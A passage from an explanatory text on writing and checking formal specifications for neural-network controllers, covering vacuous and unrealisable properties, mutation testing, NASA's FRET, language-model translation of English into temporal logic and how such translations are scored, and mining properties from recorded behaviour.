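To detect this, the engineer deletes the condition on the output and runs the query again. If the remaining conditions have no solution, the property is vacuous. The shorter query does not involve the network, so an ordinary solver can solve it almost immediately. But this check detects only rules that never apply. If the engineer had meant 25 kilometres per hour (6.9 metres per second) and typed 25, the rule would still apply between 25 and 30 metres per second, and the check would miss the error.

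The "if" part of a trajectory property may be possible but never occur. For example, the earlier rule requires that whenever the gap is below 8 metres, it must exceed 10 metres within 2 seconds. If the verifier proves that the gap never falls below 8 metres, the rule holds vacuously. This may be because the controller keeps a safe gap, so a person has to decide whether the rule is mistaken.

Sensible properties can also contradict each other. Suppose one rule requires braking whenever the gap ahead is under 10 metres and closing, and another forbids braking while a car behind is within 5 metres. In dense traffic both rules apply, and no command can satisfy them. Every network fails, and an engineer who trusts the rules may keep retraining the network. A solver can find the conflict by searching for an input that triggers both rules. Such checks are fast enough to run on large collections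 of formulas. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) generated thousands of test sentences from formulas, after discarding every formula that was trivial or that no trace could satisfy.

### Could any controller satisfy it?

A specification without contradictions may still be impossible to meet. With $b$ for "the car brakes" and $l$ for "the car ahead brakes", consider

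$$G(b \Leftrightarrow X\,l).$$

Suppose a formula requires a car to brake exactly one step before the car ahead does. Many traces satisfy this formula, including one in which neither car ever brakes. But no controller can guarantee it, because that would require knowing the other driver's next move.

A specification is realisable if some controller satisfies it whatever the environment does. To check this, a program can treat the specification as a game where the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs, then search for a strategy with which the controller always wins. For LTL, the search can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. With a continuous plant, the program has to find the states from which a controller can still succeed, as CESAR does for trains. The requirement to stay 500 feet apart is unrealisable in the encounters of ACAS Xu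 property 3, where the aircraft are less than a second apart.

### Breaking the controller on purpose

The checks above do not find rules that are missing or too weak. To find those, an engineer can deliberately break a controller and see whether it still passes. Software testers call this mutation. An engineer could try this on the original braking rule, which requires the output "brake" for every gap from 0 to 10 metres and every closing speed from 1 to 30 metres per second.

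| Broken controller | Result | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes all the time | Passes | No rule forbids needless braking |
| Brakes only when the gap is under 10 metres | Passes | The limit is too short, since losing 30 metres per second at a deceleration of 5 takes 90 metres |
| Accelerates when the closing speed is under 1 metre per second | Passes | The rule leaves out slow approaches |
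| Accelerates when the gap is between 9 and 10 metres | Fails | The rule catches this fault |

An engineer can write each of these controllers in a line or two and often work out by hand whether it passes. Such a test would have shown that a car that never brakes can pass the cruise control benchmark, and that the vancomycin specification permits a device that never gives the drug. Mutation finds only the faults that somebody thinks of, but imagining a bad controller is probably easier than noticing that a rule is missing from a list.

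### English with a fixed meaning

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English. Each FRETish sentence has exactly one translation into temporal logic. The language has six fields, but only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Requirements Formalization*).

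| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the requirement is in force | (empty, so always) |
| Condition | What triggers it | Whenever gap_small |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply | the controller |
| Shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement | shall |
| Timing | When the response is due | at the next timepoint |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy brake |

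With $s$ for gap_small and $b$ for brake, the example means

$$G(s \Rightarrow X\,b)$$

on an infinite trace. This is the formula from which people so often omit the "always". In FRETish the author cannot forget it, because the tool supplies the $G$ when the scope is empty.

The author still has to know what the permitted words mean. FRETish also allows "upon gap_small", which triggers the response only when the condition becomes true. Suppose the gap becomes small at step 1 and stays small. With "whenever", the car must brake at every step from step 2 onwards. With "upon", it must brake at step 2 but may then release the brake. Most English speakers would probably treat the two words as synonyms.

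An author can also misinterpret a vague requirement when translating it into a language with fixed meanings. Mendoza and colleagues discuss a requirement that an aircraft's autopilot "latch" a pull-up manoeuvre when a sensor exceeds its limits. One plausible FRETish version requires the pull-up at the next timepoint. An autopilot that pulled up for only one step would satisfy it, but "latch" suggests that the manoeuvre should continue. Mendoza and colleagues consider the original ambiguous about both when the pull-up starts and how long it lasts, so an author using FRETish has to choose both and may choose wrongly.

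Farrell and colleagues describe how engineers used FRET to formalise 20 requirements for a robot designed to remove space debris. The robot finds a grasping point with a camera and seizes the object with an arm, and the requirements included avoiding collisions, touching the object in the right place and limiting the force. The engineers checked the system with the program verifier Dafny and with monitors that watched it run. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had injected, much as in a mutation test. Tests on physical hardware also revealed limitations that had not appeared in simulation, where the requirements had seemed satisfied. Farrell and colleagues do not describe the grasping software as learned, so this is evidence that FRET suits autonomous robots, but only indirect evidence about neural networks.

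### Letting a language model write the formula

Most engineers would rather write ordinary English and have a language model translate it. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents an early system that shows how it arrived at a formula. Given a sentence about a signal that stays between −2 and 2 from second 2 to second 6, the model lists $G_{[2,6]}$ as the translation of the time span and $|x| < 2$ as the translation of the rest. The user can correct one part without rewriting the others. *NL2TL* (Yongchao Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses large language models.

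These early methods did poorly in later tests. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), each requirement comes with a list of the names that the formula may use, such as the signals of a particular machine. NL2TL produced a formula with the right meaning for 6.8 percent of the requirements. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, did so for 8.3 percent, or 14.7 percent with five worked examples in its prompt. Most often it wrote a valid formula with names that were not on the list. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that earlier translators depended on input in which somebody had already replaced phrases such as "street 5" with the right placeholders.

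### What counts as a correct translation?

The simplest way to score a translation is to compare its text or structure with a reference formula, but this rejects formulas that have the same meaning and are written differently. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for signal temporal logic. Their requirements often need arithmetic, such as converting 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres, so they trained a small model to call a calculator and a unit converter while it writes the formula. They scored this model and several general models by matching formula trees, which ignores the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or". People then judged the meaning of 100 random translations from each system. The table gives the results for English.

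| System | Matching trees | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

The specially trained model's large lead disappeared when people did the scoring. The model had apparently learned the benchmark's conventions, such as writing "rpm" where another model wrote "rotational_speed".

Matching a translation against a reference formula can also go wrong when the reference is incorrect or the matching is too lenient. One requirement is that a robot's gripper stay within 5 centimetres of a target whenever the gripper is close to the surface. The reference formula allowed only half a centimetre in each direction, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a conversion or template error. Their matcher also accepts numbers that differ from the reference by up to 0.1. If that tolerance is absolute, it is 10 centimetres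 here, and the matcher would accept a formula that lets the gripper stray twice as far as the requirement allows.

Testing for logical equivalence avoids most of these problems. Two LTL formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them, and programs such as Spot can decide whether two formulas are equivalent. A translator can then write "never in A and never in B" as either $G\,\neg a \land G\,\neg b$ or $G\,\neg(a \lor b)$, and both count as correct. The test still needs a correct reference formula.

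*NeuroSTAR* (2026) had no reference formulas for the driving rules it translated, so it scored its formulas by their behaviour instead. For each formula, a program computed one of the shortest traces that violate it, and two of the paper's authors judged whether that trace also broke the English rule. If it doesn't, the formula is wrong, but a wrong formula can still pass this test. Suppose the rule is to brake whenever the gap is small, and the translator writes $s \Rightarrow b$ without the "always". The shortest violation is a single step at which the gap is small and the car does not brake. This also breaks the English rule, so the formula passes. The mistake would be revealed by also judging a trace that the formula accepts, in which the car ignores a small gap at a later step.

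### How good are current models?

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest LTL results, scored by equivalence. The paper's own translator is a classifier small enough for a robot's onboard computer. It answers fixed questions about an instruction rather than generating text, and templates turn the answers into a formula. For an instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, four questions are enough: whether there is a place to visit, which one, whether there is a place to avoid, and which one. For more deeply nested formulas, the classifier instead picks one symbol at a time, starting from the outermost operator.

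| Test | Small classifier | Best small language model trained on the same data | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions to a robot that visits places, moves objects and takes photos | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences about colours, with formula shapes absent from the training data | 66.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands to a rover in a mine | 95.4% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

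Every output of the classifier is a well-formed formula, and an engineer can work out in advance which formulas it can produce. For the first test, Schön and colleagues calculated that its templates could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas. Any errors on those 674 therefore came from wrong answers to the questions.

Even the best result in the table leaves about 17 of the 599 rover commands mistranslated. For STL, Ye and colleagues reported much lower accuracy in May 2026, probably partly because they used older general models and partly because 73 percent of the requirements in their benchmark need a calculation, such as a unit conversion. They conclude that their system is not accurate enough to work unsupervised in safety-critical systems and should draft formulas for experts to review.

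### Typical errors

Valid syntax is a poor sign of correct meaning. In Andresel, Mateis and colleagues' *LTLGuard* (2026), the largest of four compact models wrote valid formulas for 95.7 percent of the requirements without help, but only 68.5 percent had the right meaning.

Ye and colleagues sorted 75 wrong translations by GPT-5.4, some of which contained more than one error. In 30, the model had invented a temporal event; in 26, numbers or units were wrong; and in 26, a signal name was ambiguous. One requirement applied if an electric current "surges past" 75 amperes. In the reference formula, it applies whenever the current is above 75. GPT-5.4 wrote a condition that is true only at the moment the current crosses 75 from below. If the current is already at 80 when the recording starts and stays there, the condition is never true and the requirement has no effect.

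ReasonSTL made a mistake that people often make too. During a manoeuvre of 120 seconds, an antenna's pitch $p$ must stay below 1.2 degrees, and whenever it exceeds 0.8 it must fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds:

$$G_{[0,120]}\big(p < 1.2 \;\land\; (p > 0.8 \Rightarrow F_{[0,15]}(p < 0.5))\big).$$

The model closed the bracket too early:

$$G_{[0,120]}(p < 1.2) \;\land\; \big(p > 0.8 \Rightarrow F_{[0,15]}(p < 0.5)\big).$$

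In the second formula, the recovery rule applies only at second 0. An antenna that starts at 0.3 degrees, drifts to 1 degree and stays there satisfies this formula but violates the first. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) had already reported that a language model's formulas followed the English closely but lacked the necessary temporal operators.

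### An accurate translation of the wrong intention

Sometimes a sentence has more than one correct translation. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The last phrase may apply only to reaching C,

$$\varphi_1 = F_{[0,10]}B \;\lor\; \big(F_{[0,10]}C \land G_{[0,10]}\neg A\big),$$

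or to the whole instruction,

$$\varphi_2 = F_{[0,10]}(B \lor C) \;\land\; G_{[0,10]}\neg A.$$

A robot that drives through A on its way to B satisfies $\varphi_1$ but violates $\varphi_2$. The difference matters a great deal if A is a group of people, and a translator that returns only one formula does not show the user that another exists. Fushimi and colleagues' program therefore keeps several grammatical analyses of a sentence, merges those that lead to the same formula, and returns each distinct formula with a plausibility score.

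An unambiguous sentence may also express a bad rule. If an engineer asks for a gap of at least 10 metres at all times, $G(gap \ge 10)$ is a perfect translation, but 10 metres is far too little at motorway speed. Accuracy scores cannot detect this problem because they compare the formula with the sentence, or with somebody's reading of it, not with what would be safe.

### Showing where two formulas differ

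The robot's drive through A is a distinguishing trace, which one formula accepts and the other rejects. Programs can find such traces. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) translates both formulas into automata, simple machines that read a finite trace step by step and accept or reject it at the end. It then combines them into a third automaton, which accepts a trace if exactly one of the other two does. The program can ask the user about any trace that the third automaton accepts, and either answer eliminates one formula. If there is no such trace, the formulas are equivalent. The program searches a pool of short traces first, which keeps many of the questions short.

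A program that compares candidate formulas in pairs may need to ask the user 15 questions to choose among 16 formulas. ARTEMIS, a system by Mendoza and colleagues, looks for traces that about half of the remaining candidates accept, so four answers can be enough. It also makes each question simpler. A language model divides the requirement into FRETish fragments, such as "upon limit" or "whenever limit" for the autopilot, and the user then judges short traces about one fragment at a time. On five sets of real requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it reduced the user's effort by a factor of 2.5 on average.

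The right formula has to be among the candidates, so it helps if they differ in plausible ways. Prasad and colleagues suggest generating them by asking several language models, asking one model repeatedly, or mutating a formula. Some of their mutations imitate known human misconceptions, such as a missing "always". Their tool, PICK, drops a candidate only after two of the user's judgements contradict it, so a single slip can't eliminate the right formula. The last remaining candidate must also accept at least one example that the user accepted. If no candidate survives, the user may have misjudged some examples or may want incompatible things, or the models may never have produced the right formula.

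Examples can separate the candidates in a fixed list, but they can't always identify one formula among all possible ones. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) compares "eventually $p$" with "$p$ within $n$ steps". A trace in which $p$ first occurs after step $n$ separates the two, but for any finite set of examples, $n$ can be large enough that both formulas give the same answers. If a user has judged only short drives, those judgments may therefore fit both a property with a deadline and one without.

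### Mining properties from recorded behaviour

Specification mining searches for a formula that fits a set of examples. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys such methods for LTL. Some use only good traces, others also need bad ones, and some tolerate mislabeled traces. Methods based on constraint solving or systematic search can guarantee finding the smallest formula that separates the good traces from the bad, but methods based on neural networks can't.

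The smallest formula that separates good drives from bad ones may have nothing to do with safety. If the headlights were on in all the good drives and off in all the bad ones, "headlights on" separates them. The tool in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* tries to avoid such formulas by also using an English explanation of the task. A language model turns the explanation into a rough formula, which the tool uses as a template and adjusts to fit the recorded traces.

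Without bad examples, a formula that is always true fits the data as well as any other, so the method needs a reason to prefer a stricter one. For STL, an engineer can fix a template such as

$$G_{[0,4]}(gap \ge c)$$

and let a program find the largest $c$ that every recorded drive satisfies. The gaps from the earlier example (12, 9, 6, 7 and 11 metres) give $c = 6$. If the data also include a drive in which the gap fell to 3 metres, $c$ drops to 3.

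The last step shows why mining properties can be circular. One careless drive has weakened the rule, so a verifier would now approve a controller that follows at 3 metres. To label that drive as bad, the engineer must already know that 3 metres is too close, which is what the property was supposed to establish.

### Activation patterns and specification networks

Some concepts are too complicated for any template, and for these the property can contain part of a neural network, as in the activation patterns that Geng and colleagues proposed. Their proof for the digit 1 used the units that had the same state in at least 99 percent of that digit's training images, and this pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images. A threshold of 100 percent left fewer units in the pattern, which then matched 1,124 test images but was too loose to exclude misreadings. At 90 percent, the pattern matched only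 126. Whoever picks the threshold therefore decides how much of the input space the property covers, and may be tempted to pick whatever makes the proof succeed.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether one image could match the patterns of two different digits. With the loosest patterns, this was possible for every pair of digits, but with the 99 percent threshold, they proved that it was impossible for any pair. This check can't show that each pattern describes the right digit.

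Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, train a separate specification network instead. Nobody can describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, but a second network $g$ can learn to recognise them. The property for a driving network $f$ is then

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

A verifier can treat this as a query about two networks with the same input. Specification networks can also restrict a property to realistic images. Xie and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images and usually reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. When they limited a property of handwritten digits to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the two counterexamples they show were meaningful images from the digits' distribution. Without the restriction, the counterexamples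 were often random noise.

Xie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on ten kinds of German traffic signs and used a verifier to check whether the tested network recognises a sign whenever the specification network does. The verifier proved this for every pair, but the researchers believe the property was vacuously true, because the images had only 16 by 16 pixels and the specification network did not detect the sign. A separate query for any image that makes the specification network output "yes" could have settled the matter.

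The property can also be vacuous for only some inputs, which is harder to notice. If the specification network misses stop signs covered in snow, the property's "if" part is false for those images and the proof does not cover them. The driving network is likely to miss the same signs if both networks learned from the same photographs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data and, preferably, with a different architecture. If the two networks disagree about an image, a person still has to check which one is wrong.

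Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a driving network and an image generator on the same simulator recordings. The generator represents each image as a short list of numbers, and Parameshwaran and Wang mark out regions of these numbers according to the steering action in the recordings. The property requires the driving network to steer left for every image that the generator produces from the "left" region. This test can show that the network departs from its training data, for example when the images are blurred or darker than usual. But if the recordings contain a wrong turn, the network may learn it and the property may require it, in which case the verifier will not report an error.

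It is safer to have an expert review mined properties than to adopt them directly as requirements. An engineer who sees a mined distance of $c = 3$ can look up the drive that produced it and decide whether the driver was careless or the traffic was slow. If the traffic was slow, the rule probably needs a distance that depends on speed, which the template did not allow.
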